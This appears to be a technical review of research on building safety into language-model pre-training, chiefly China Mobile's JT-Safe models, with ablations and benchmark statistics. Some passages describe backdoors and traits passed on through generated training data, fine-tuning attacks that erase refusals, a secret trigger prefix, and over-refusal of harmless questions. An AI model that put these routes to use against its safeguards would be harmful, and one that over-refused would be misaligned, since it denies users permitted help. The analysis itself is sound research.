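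A fault can be invisible in individual documents even when nobody intends harm. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it generated examples of Gemini doing this. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team now has a language model scan batches of documents for recurring patterns, then counts how common each pattern is in the whole set.

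A model can also pass on traits that its text doesn't show. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model instructed to answer in German wrote only lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on a mixture of these and ordinary lists, began to answer some users in German. This transfer seems to require that the writer and the learner start from the same model. SafeLM should therefore avoid it, because a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote the web pages in SafeLM's training data. A company is more exposed if it uses its current model to write training data for a further-trained version of that model.

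Source labels could add to the risk. A backdoor of this kind needs a feature that appears in the poisoned examples but not the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies a document's source, such as templates or tags. Metadata conditioning does the opposite by giving each source its own label. If one of the models that wrote the corpus had an unwanted trait, the trained model might show it only when a prompt contained that source's label, and a safety test without labels would miss it. Nobody has tested this in pre-training. A developer could check for it by running the same safety tests on the finished model with each of the main labels in the prompt.

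## Choosing when to add the material and keeping its effect

A developer can add safety material from the first token of pre-training, partway through, or in continued training of a finished model. Early material can shape everything the model learns afterwards, but revising late material requires less retraining. China Mobile could revise its DWC and rerun that stage with about a quarter as many tokens as the 6.2 trillion it used to pre-train the first JT-Safe. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues for adding specialised data as early as possible, because a developer who relies on fine-tuning alone needs a larger model to reach the same performance, and larger models cost more to run. But that argument is about skill in a subject, and safety may follow a different pattern.

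### Four starting points

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* directly tests how timing affects safety. Its five authors had all worked on SafeLM, and they reused its rewritten documents, refusal dialogues, moral lessons and harmfulness tags. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, adding this material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, each model was trained only on documents rated safe. A fourth model was trained only on safe documents throughout.

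The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR). In ordinary decoding, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely options. SafeBeam uses the tags to steer the output away from harmful text.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | 20% | 0% |
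| Attack strings optimised against the model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary decoding, the model that read only safe documents was the least safe base model. This agrees with the SafeLM ablation, in which deleting harmful documents raised the ASR. SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the tag, so it makes sense that a model with more practice usually did better. The optimised attacks were an exception, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that adding safety material too early may interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules, but they did not test this.

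An earlier start also means more safety material. The model that started at 0% received it throughout all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60% received it only during the last 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer. There could still be an ideal amount, and a start at 20% or 60% may just come closer to it. Under SafeBeam, where the earliest start usually did best, the amount alone could explain the result.

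The earliest start also gave the highest average on seven benchmarks of general ability:

| Start of safety material | Average of seven | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never (safe documents only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The first and last models' total scores on the seven benchmarks differ by 8 points, and TriviaQA accounts for 6.7 of them. In the SafeLM ablation, adding rewritten documents had slightly lowered TriviaQA scores. The results may differ because these models answered without seeing solved examples. Refusal dialogues contain questions and replies, so they may have taught the models how to answer a question without teaching them more facts.

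### The same material, early or late

Minder and colleagues separated the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model's data included an AI assistant's reflections on other documents throughout pre-training. Another model's data included the reflections only in the last stretch, when the researchers showed it the annotated documents again but trained it only on the reflections. Both models therefore trained on the same tokens.

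Starting early helped with values. On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the early model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did about as well as a model that had never read reflections. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late one favoured learning and creativity. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one.

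The early model's advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller experiment, which trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may underestimate the value of starting early. But the researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to two written options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The advantage also depended on post-training with answers in the style of the reflections.

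Tice and colleagues found a smaller benefit from starting early. After post-training, their models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when documents about well-behaved AI appeared throughout training, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. Those documents closely matched many of the test questions, so the models had to generalise less than in the dilemmas. Developers may therefore have good reason to start at the first token if they want the model to apply its values in new situations, but they have little reason to do so if they mainly want refusals.

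The very end of training isn't always the best place for material added late. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that put the same high-quality data into different tenths of a training run. The study also measured the finished model's loss on the data it had read at each point in training. The high-quality data worked best where this loss was lowest. When the learning rate drops in steps, that point can come well before the end.

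### JT-Safe's schedule

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. In its simplest form, a step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights, ηₜ is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current text rises fastest. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces random variation in the weights but also reduces the influence of the text read at that point.

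Feng and colleagues trained the first JT-Safe in three stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Material | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 trillion | General text | Rises to 0.0002, then stays constant |
| 2 | 1.5 trillion | DWC, with more code, mathematics and science | Falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 |
| 3 | 200 billion | The same types of data in longer sequences | Falls by another factor of ten |

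The DWC stage began after 73% of the tokens, later than any of the starts tested with SafeLM's material. During the stage, the learning rate fell along half a cosine wave and averaged 0.00011, about 55% of the rate used for most of the general text. For the last DWC documents, it was 10% of that rate. Later text also had less chance to overwrite DWC, so the lower learning rate doesn't mean that the model remembered it less well.

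Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, studied this trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Saving the best documents for last worked better than a random order when the learning rate was constant, but most of this advantage disappeared with the usual decay. They got good results by stopping the decay at about a third of the peak rate, whereas JT-Safe's DWC stage ended at a tenth. Combining a gentler decay with averaged checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) raised benchmark scores by an average of 1.64% over random order with ordinary decay. The benchmarks measured general ability, and the models were trained on only 30 billion tokens.

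### What averaging checkpoints can do

For JT-Safe-V2, Feng and colleagues replaced the learning-rate decay with a high, constant rate after warm-up. They saved checkpoints at fixed intervals, averaged them in several ways, tested each average on validation data and started the next stage from the best one. The first JT-Safe also used merged checkpoints, so the main change is the constant learning rate.

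Averaging can replace decay because it also shrinks the most recent changes. Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints, starting with weights θ₁, and the weights then change by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. The last checkpoint is θ₁ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃, but the average of all four is

θ₁ + ¾Δ₁ + ½Δ₂ + ¼Δ₃

*WSM* (2025) shows how to approximate various decay schedules by averaging checkpoints. Unlike a decay over the whole stage, averaging reduces the influence of only the text read between the first and last averaged checkpoints. If a developer averaged over the last 100 billion tokens of a 1.5-trillion-token DWC stage, about 93% of the DWC would keep its full influence. Feng and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints they averaged or how far apart these were.

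ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), which Feng and colleagues cite, gives good evidence that averaging checkpoints improves a model's ability. Averaging raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 54.3 to 61.6. In a smaller model, averaging at a constant learning rate did about as well as ordinary learning-rate decay over 250 billion tokens. The ByteDance researchers also used averaged weights to restart training runs that had become unstable. Other developers merge checkpoints too, including for the final base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

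The constant learning rate could improve safety by preserving the influence of DWC and making post-training more effective. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues found that models trained without decay performed better after fine-tuning (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). But if such models are easier to change in general, they might also lose their refusals more easily when someone else fine-tunes them. This would matter for JT-Safe-V2-35B, whose weights are public.

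Averaging preserves whatever the checkpoints have in common, including errors and harmful answers as well as true statements and refusals. Choosing the best average could favour safety if the validation data included safety tests, but Feng and colleagues don't say that it did. They call their procedure "high-certainty", meaning that training is more stable and depends less on a planned end date, but a model trained stably can still state falsehoods with confidence.

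Feng and colleagues also claim that starting each stage from an averaged checkpoint prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier knowledge. Averaging may reduce forgetting within a stage, but it can't restore knowledge the model lost before the first of the averaged checkpoints. They report no test that compares forgetting or safety with and without the new schedule.

### Keeping the effect in later training

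A more direct way to prevent forgetting is to repeat some of the earlier training data during later training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and adding the material early gave no clear protection. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training (5% of the number of chemistry examples), the ASR stayed at about 2% for every model. On tests of values, all the models got worse without the repeated examples, but those that received the material early still scored higher than the others.

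Someone who downloads the weights can leave these examples out. In that case, pre-training on the material can help, at least for some methods. *Beyond Safe Data* found that fine-tuning erased the habit of writing safety verdicts more slowly when the model had learned it in both pre-training and post-training than when it had learned it only in post-training.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken the effect of added material. Baines and colleagues tested this with their invented charter for assigning crews. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples where following the charter and choosing the lowest price gave the same answer, documents about the charter raised the model's tendency to follow it by 34 points. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the documents made a difference of only 8 points. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter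 word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

This is relevant to JT-Safe because both versions went through reinforcement learning after pre-training. For the first version, Feng and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model so that the model could explore more freely. That also leaves it freer to move away from what it learned from DWC. But their rewards include safety and factual accuracy, so the same training continues to reinforce the behaviour they want.

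### A default prefix for short questions

Users' questions carry no labels, so Feng and colleagues put a default prefix in JT-Safe-V2's system prompt that asks for careful and safe responses. Suppose a resident of Port Ellery asks, "Can I go home after a chlorine leak?" The method would work as follows, with invented wording:

1. **Add the prefix.** The developer puts "Consider the question carefully, answer precisely and put safety first" in front of the question.
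2. **Collect answers.** A teacher model answers the prefixed question. A filter might keep an answer that tells the resident to wait for the emergency services to declare the area safe, and reject one that says the gas will be gone within an hour.
3. **Fine-tune.** The developer trains the model to give the accepted answer when it reads the prefix and the question.
4. **Use it by default.** After release, the system inserts the prefix automatically, so the resident types only the question.

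If c is the prefix, x the question and y₁ … yₙ the tokens of the accepted answer, fine-tuning minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c, x)

Nothing in this formula refers to DWC, so a model that had never read a labelled document could also lower this loss.

### Does the prefix activate knowledge?

Feng and colleagues say the prefix activates knowledge from DWC, which is plausible even though the prefix contains none of the facts in a DWC label. After reading many labelled documents, the model may have learned how careful, authoritative text differs from careless text. It would then already know how to write careful text, and fine-tuning would only have to teach it to do so when it sees the prefix.

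But a prefix can change a model's behaviour without any such knowledge. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and 11 examples of safe answers to harmful questions. Without a prefix on the safety examples, the attack success rate was 34.91%. When they put a prefix of 150 random tokens before the safety examples, and later before users' questions, the rate was 3.64%, close to the original model's 3.27%. The meaningless prefix was enough to bring back the refusals the model had learned in its earlier safety training.

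Wang and colleagues kept their prefix secret because a user who guessed it could try to override it. A prefix in ordinary language is easier to guess, and anyone who runs JT-Safe-V2-35B on their own computer can leave it out. Minder and colleagues found a similar dependence on a cue when they replaced the special token that introduced the assistant's answers with a different marker. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all their models, though the models' values changed little.

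The same study suggests that the answers used in fine-tuning may matter more than the prefix. Minder and colleagues tried to make values learned in pre-training appear in the finished assistant by matching the style of the post-training answers and the token that introduced them. Matching the style had a large effect on the moral dilemma results, but matching the token had little. By analogy, much of the benefit that Feng and colleagues attribute to their prefix could come from the teacher's well-chosen answers.

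In a comparison relevant to activation, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned JT-Safe-V2 and three Qwen models with and without "meta-information". Including it raised JT-Safe-V2's score on TruthfulQA by 4.94 points, while the changes for the Qwen models ranged from −0.26 to +1.39. On Chinese-SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, JT-Safe-V2 gained 2.53 points and the Qwen models gained between 0.20 and 0.74.

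Activation would produce this pattern, since only JT-Safe-V2 had been pre-trained on DWC. But the Qwen models also differ from JT-Safe-V2 in architecture, the rest of their training data and earlier post-training. JT-Safe-V2 had the lowest starting score of the four on TruthfulQA, which left it more room to improve. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix, because Feng and colleagues describe the meta-information as covering the factual, logical and cognitive layers of DWC.

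A better experiment would start with two base models trained on the same documents, one with DWC labels and one without. The researchers would fine-tune both on the same prefixed questions and answers, then test each with and without the prefix. The benefit that depends on DWC would be

(DWC model with prefix − DWC model without) − (plain model with prefix − plain model without)

Suppose the prefix raises the DWC model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 80% to 92%, and the plain model's rate from 78% to 90%. Both rates rise by 12 points, so the prefix works like any other instruction. If the plain model's rate rises by only 4 points, to 82%, the 8-point difference between the two gains depends on the labels.

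The researchers could also check whether the prefix brings out something that fine-tuning never taught. Minder and colleagues did this for their written set of values by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article. The model whose pre-training data included reflections still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. For DWC, the researchers could leave water treatment out of the fine-tuning data, then ask both models about a false water treatment claim that appeared in pre-training only on pages labelled as unreliable. If the prefix made the DWC model reject the claim more often, but not the plain model, the prefix would be activating what the DWC model had learned from the labels.

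## Judging whether the added context caused the gain

A fair test of JT-Safe's prefix would compare models that differ only in that prefix, and the labels need the same kind of test. A model trained on DWC might beat another model because of its labels, but it might also win because of better documents, different post-training or luck.

### Six controls

A developer who wants to know whether labels in pre-training made a model safer needs six controls:

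1. **The same documents without labels.** A second model reads the same texts in the same order, with the labels removed. Without this control, better documents could explain the gain.
2. **Shuffled labels.** A third model reads the same documents, each with the labels of another document chosen at random. The Port Ellery news item might carry the date and source of a recipe blog. If this model does just as well, the information in the labels did not cause the gain.
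3. **The same post-training.** Every model gets the same examples, rewards and number of steps.
4. **Several runs.** The developer trains each version more than once with different random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe give different scores.
5. **Over-refusal.** The developer also counts refusals of harmless requests, since a model can look safer by refusing more of everything.
6. **Attacks after fine-tuning.** The developer fine-tunes each finished model on harmless data and on harmful data, then repeats the safety tests. The main argument for changing pre-training is that post-training wears off, so this is where labels should help most.

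Shuffling is a stricter control than the random codes in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, because those codes still indicated which pages came from the same website. This control matters in practice because Fan and colleagues got about two fifths of the benefit of web addresses from five tokens that carried no information about the document. They also ran every configuration that beat ordinary training with three random seeds and reported the mean. Repeating only these configurations guards against lucky successes, but it doesn't correct results that fell short because of an unlucky seed.

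The table shows which of these controls China Mobile used.

| Control | JT-Safe | JT-Safe-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents without labels | Probably, but the description is unclear | Apparently, for tests of knowledge only |
| Shuffled labels | No | No |
| Same post-training | Not stated | No comparison with a post-trained model that lacked DWC |
| Several runs | None reported | None reported |
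| Over-refusal | One XSTest score of unclear meaning | Not reported |
| Attacks after fine-tuning | No | No |

Some of these gaps are understandable. At the speed assumed earlier, one run of JT-Safe's DWC stage takes about 220,000 chip hours, so three versions with three runs each would take about two million chip hours. But China Mobile could have run the full set on a much smaller model, and the last two controls need no new pre-training. The SafeLM ablation included this kind of fine-tuning test for every model.

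### The four models of version 1

For the first JT-Safe, Feng and colleagues compared a base model trained without DWC, a base model trained with it, and a post-trained version of each. The table gives most of their results. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Base, no DWC | Base, DWC | Post-trained, no DWC | Post-trained, DWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames | 80.70 | 84.35 | 97.98 | 99.38 |
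| XSTest | 84.19 | 86.59 | 93.33 | 94.76 |
| Forbidden | 82.74 | 87.03 | 99.13 | 99.44 |
| StrongReject | 84.26 | 84.20 | 92.05 | 95.71 |
| **Average of the four safety tests** | **82.97** | **85.54** | **95.62** | **97.32** |
| ChineseSimpleQA (short factual questions) | 29.10 | 29.70 | 59.30 | 69.80 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 77.37 | 80.07 | 79.53 | 80.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 54.07 | 49.76 | 60.14 | 65.12 |
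| IFEVAL (following instructions) | 54.34 | 64.99 | 86.12 | 89.28 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.37 | 41.92 | 50.00 | 66.81 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.60 | 51.80 | 80.10 | 84.84 |

On the report's 15 benchmarks, the base model with DWC did better on 12, worse on two and the same on one. After post-training, the DWC model did better on 14 and tied on the other. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, so China Mobile's full recipe very probably produced a better model. It is much less clear which part of the recipe was responsible.

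The safety scores of the base models are hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues describe them as refusal rates, but a base model rarely refuses, and a judge could count an irrelevant continuation as safe. The gain of 2.57 points could therefore mean that the DWC model refused more often or that it gave irrelevant continuations more often. DWC made no difference to the base model's score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. It also made almost no difference on ChineseSimpleQA, though a base model may lose marks there for the form of its answers even when it has learned the fact.

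### Did only the labels change?

The mathematics scores suggest that the two base models were trained on different texts. With DWC, the base model solved 81 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Labels that give a document's date or publisher don't teach a model algebra. JT-Safe's difficulty label, which marks problems that need step-by-step reasoning, might help a little, but a gain of 16 points looks more like the result of extra mathematics in the training data.

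The DWC stage included extra mathematics, code and science. Feng and colleagues also collected and generated many worked solutions for their pre-training data. For the comparison, they kept the knowledge-rich data unchanged and replaced the DWC with what they call "data without DWC". This probably means the same documents with the labels removed, but it could also mean different documents. In that case, if the worked solutions counted as DWC, the comparison model may never have read them.

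The same doubt applies to safety. The DWC stage included what the report calls "safety annotation data", which could mean risk labels on existing documents or additional documents about safety. Additional documents could improve a model's answers to harmful requests even if the labels did nothing. The lower training loss with DWC doesn't show whether the labels made the model safer, since any informative label lowers the loss.

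On MMLU-Pro, the base model with DWC scored 4.31 points lower, although it scored 2.70 points higher on the easier MMLU. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't account for a drop of this size. Higuchi and colleagues found that labels can help on one task and hurt on another, but in their experiments the harm came with short prompts. MMLU-Pro questions list up to ten possible answers and are mostly longer than MMLU questions, so a different explanation seems more likely. After post-training, the DWC model scored 4.98 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Feng and colleagues do not discuss this reversal.

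### Was the post-training the same?

Feng and colleagues see a "powerful synergy" between DWC and post-training. The safety scores show one when the effect is measured as the share of failures removed, but not when it is measured in points. DWC added 2.57 points to the safety average before post-training and 1.70 points after it. Because the post-trained models had far fewer failures left to remove, DWC removed about 39% of the failures after post-training, compared with about 15% in the base model.

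The case for synergy is stronger on two benchmarks where DWC had almost no effect on the base model. After post-training, the DWC model led by 3.66 points on StrongReject and by 10.50 on ChineseSimpleQA. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning brought out what the model had learned from DWC. This is possible, since a model might learn from labels which sources are reliable but use that knowledge only once training rewards accurate answers.

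Different post-training would produce the same pattern, and the report does not rule this out. It describes the post-training of the model without DWC as "extensive" and that of JT-Safe as "comprehensive", but does not say that the two were identical. Several parts of the procedure use DWC directly. The authors used DWC data to write example answers, and they named their datasets for both stages of post-training "with World Context". One reward checks whether reliable training documents support an answer. DWC contains the ratings that identify reliable documents, so a model trained without DWC may have received a weaker form of this reward, or none.

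Applying JT-Safe's exact post-training to the base model without DWC would separate the two explanations. A ChineseSimpleQA score near 69.80 would indicate that post-training caused the gain. If the score stayed near 59.30, that would point to the pre-training data, and the first two controls could then show whether the labels or the documents mattered.

### What an XSTest score means

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the only benchmark in version 1 that could measure over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Two annotators classed each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14%.

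JT-Safe's report lists XSTest among its safety tests and gives one score per model, without explaining what the score counts. If it is the share of all 450 prompts that the model handled correctly, JT-Safe's 94.76 means about 24 errors. Even if every error were a refusal of a harmless question, the model would have refused at most 24 of the 250 harmless questions, or just under 10%, which is far better than Llama 2. But if the score is the share of the 200 harmful prompts that the model refused, it doesn't measure over-refusal.

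The scores don't resolve this. Three of the four do not correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 450, 250 or 200, so Feng and colleagues may have averaged several answers to each prompt or given partial credit.

### How much could be chance?

A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those questions as a random sample from all the questions of that kind that someone could have written. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

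SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For two models A and B, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A−B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the difference could easily be due to the choice of questions.

Assume that JT-Safe's XSTest scores cover all 450 prompts, with one answer per prompt marked right or wrong. For the two post-trained models, the calculation is:

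1. **Without DWC.** √(0.9333 × 0.0667 / 450) ≈ 0.0118, or 1.18 points.
2. **With DWC.** √(0.9476 × 0.0524 / 450) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05 points.
3. **Difference.** √(1.18² + 1.05²) ≈ 1.58 points.
4. **Interval.** 94.76 − 93.33 = 1.43, and 1.43 ± 1.96 × 1.58 runs from about −1.7 to +4.5.

The improvement is about six prompts, and the data are also consistent with DWC making the model slightly worse on this test. The two base models differ by 2.40 points, with an interval of about −2.2 to +7.0. If the scores cover only the 200 harmful prompts, all these standard errors are 1.5 times larger.

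The calculation treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Because they answered the same ones, a paired comparison would be more precise. It subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each question, so that questions both models find hard no longer add noise. With a correlation of ρ between the two sets of marks, the standard error becomes

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

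A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 1.58 to 1.12 points. The interval would then run from −0.8 to +3.6, which still includes zero. The correlation would have to be about 0.8 or higher for the interval to exclude zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparison because it improves precision without further testing. Paired comparison requires results for each question, which China Mobile has not published.

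Real errors may be larger than the formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. It also describes a simple check called a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between the sets must be noise, so a claimed improvement should be clearly larger than that difference.

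XSTest alone therefore provides little evidence for DWC. The safety tests together provide more, since the post-trained DWC model did better on all four. But calculations of this kind don't account for the randomness of training. They can show that one trained model is better than another, but a second pair of training runs might have come out differently.

### The lead of 1.79 points

In the abstract of the first report, Feng and colleagues claim an average improvement of 1.79% on safety and trustworthiness over "the Qwen model of a similar scale". The figure is the mean of two differences in points, not a relative improvement, between JT-Safe and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. JT-Safe scored 1.70 points higher on the average of the four safety tests (97.32 against 95.62) and 1.88 points higher on ChineseSimpleQA, a factual quiz (69.80 against 67.92). About half of the claimed improvement therefore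 comes from that one quiz.

| Model | Four safety tests | ChineseSimpleQA | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile's model without DWC | 95.62 | 59.30 | 77.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.98 | 67.32 | 80.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.62 | 67.92 | 81.77 |
| JT-Safe | 97.32 | 69.80 | 83.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.63 | 81.08 | 89.36 |

China Mobile's model without DWC had the same safety average as Qwen3-30B, to two decimal places, so ordinary post-training was enough to match Qwen3-30B on safety. Only the version with DWC had the 1.70-point lead. On ChineseSimpleQA, DWC and any other changes that came with it moved the model from 8.62 points behind Qwen3-30B to slightly ahead.

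"Similar scale" refers to total size. Qwen3-30B uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while JT-Safe uses all 35.4 billion, so JT-Safe does roughly 12 times as much computation per token. However, China Mobile trained JT-Safe on only 6.2 trillion tokens, while leading models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion, according to the report. Matching such models with less text is an achievement, but a comparison with Qwen can't isolate the effect of labels because the two companies' models differ in almost every respect.

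JT-Safe's largest lead was on industry tasks, where it scored 51.95 and the best competing model, Qwen3-235B, scored 40.60. The model without DWC scored 48.80, so most of that lead came from something other than DWC. Both tests also come from CCR-Bench, a benchmark created by China Mobile's own researchers.

### Safety scores of version 2

For JT-Safe-V2, Feng and colleagues expanded the safety tests from four to 21, although they give the number as 20 in the text. The table shows the average result for each category of test.

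| Category (number of tests) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-35B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | JT-Safe-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core values (3) | 97.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Toxic and harmful content (10) | 91.2 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 97.9 |
| Bias (1) | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Resistance to attacks (4) | 87.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 98.0 |
| Safety knowledge (1) | 81.3 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 97.8 |
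| Trustworthiness (2) | 81.2 | 87.0 | 74.8 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| All tests (21) | 90.1 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 97.0 |

JT-Safe-V2 has the best overall average. It ranks first alone on ten tests, ties for first on two and trails at least one other model on nine. This is a good result for a model of its size, and it supports the paper's description of the model as consistent. Its lowest score is 81.57, while three of the other four models score below 80 on at least one test. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, has a slightly higher lowest score of 81.88.

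About 80% of JT-Safe-V2's lead over Qwen3.5-35B, the rival closest in size, comes from three of the 21 tests: RagTruth (claims that supplied documents don't support), ChineseSafetyQA (factual questions about safety in China) and AgentHarm (harmful tasks that a model is asked to carry out with tools). On the other 18 tests, JT-Safe-V2 leads by an average of 0.6 points.

Many of the tests are too easy to separate good models. JT-Safe-V2 scores above 99 on nine of them, and on the core values test CValues all five models score between 99.75 and 100. By Miller's formula, if two models score near 99.5% on a test of 1,000 questions, a gap of less than about 0.6 points could plausibly be due to the choice of questions. High scores on ordinary harmful requests also don't guarantee resistance to attack, as the prefilling results in *Beyond Safe Data* showed.

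The new list of benchmarks leaves out XSTest, and the report gives no over-refusal rate. Version 2 needs such a test more than version 1 did, because its default prefix tells the model to put safety first. When Röttger and colleagues gave a Mistral model a system prompt with safety instructions, it produced fewer unsafe answers, but full refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they used the prefix in their safety tests. If they did, part of JT-Safe-V2's lead could come from the prefix, and the other models might have improved with a similar instruction.

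The report also contains errors that favour the model or make the results harder to check. It says JT-Safe-V2 has the highest TruthfulQA score, at 81.57, but the table beside the text lists 81.88 for Qwen3-235B. The difference is less than three of the test's 817 questions, so "level with the best" would have been accurate. The reference for the safety test Airbench leads to a benchmark for models that process audio, probably because the two benchmarks have similar names.

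### General ability and agents

On tests of general ability, Feng and colleagues compare JT-Safe-V2 with scores labelled "SOTA with Equivalent Parameters", meaning the state of the art at its size. They don't name the model or models that produced those scores. JT-Safe-V2 scores higher on 19 of 25 benchmarks, so they conclude that safety did not reduce general ability.

Some of the winning margins are hard to believe. On GaokaoBench, which uses questions from China's university entrance exam, the rival scored 27.76 and JT-Safe-V2 scored 92.28. In the same report, three Qwen models score at least 84 on C-Eval, another collection of Chinese exam questions. A leading model that scores as low as 27.76 probably gave its answers in a form the marking software couldn't read. The rival's 65.27 on HellaSwag, an old test of common sense, also looks low.

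Results for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, were mixed:

| Agent benchmark | Unnamed rival | JT-Safe-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 72.90 | 73.69 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 48.10 | 70.00 |
| SEAL (difficult questions with web search) | 57.40 | 32.11 |
| GAIA-text (research tasks) | 84.50 | 63.11 |

The low score on SEAL is the most relevant to DWC. SEAL consists of factual questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, so answering them requires judging which sources are reliable. If source and credibility labels had trained JT-Safe-V2 to weigh its sources, it should have had an advantage, but it scored 25 points below the rival model. It may instead be poor at searching, which would also explain its result on GAIA-text. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agent ability needs more work.

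### What version 2's ablations tested

Version 2 includes two ablations of DWC, and neither measures refusal of harmful requests. In one, Feng and colleagues continued pre-training a well-trained checkpoint with and without labels. They tracked scores on MMLU and on two Chinese knowledge tests, C-Eval and CMMLU. The model with labels scored higher on all three from early in the run onward.

This is China Mobile's best evidence that labels in pre-training help, because both models started from the same weights and the authors describe the labels as the only difference. It also suggests that a developer can add labels late. But without a comparison using shuffled labels, the experiment can't show whether the model benefited from facts about the document's origin. Version 2's annotations also include causes, chains of reasoning and possibly summaries of key points, which could raise exam scores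 without making the model more careful about sources.

The other ablation is the fine-tuning comparison mentioned earlier in the discussion of the default prefix. The table shows how much each model's score changed on each test when the fine-tuning data included labels.

| Model | Chinese-SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT-Safe-V2 | +2.53 | +4.94 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
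| Qwen3-235B | +0.60 | −0.26 | −1.54 | −2.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.74 | +1.26 | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.20 | +1.39 | +1.39 | −0.09 |

JT-Safe-V2 is the only model that improved on all four tests by more than a few hundredths of a point. The paper concludes that labels work when the model has seen them before and can otherwise act as noise, and the drops in Qwen3-235B's scores fit this. JT-Safe-V2's gain on TruthfulQA, from 81.52 to 86.46, is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, with a 95% interval of roughly +1.4 to +8.5. Its gain on Chinese-SimpleQA, which has 3,000 questions, is borderline because the interval runs from about 0 to +5.1.

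On TruthfulQA, JT-Safe-V2 with labels still scored slightly below Qwen3-235B without labels, at 86.46 against 87.22. The fine-tuning ablation varied only the labels in fine-tuning, so it can't show what labels in pre-training contributed.

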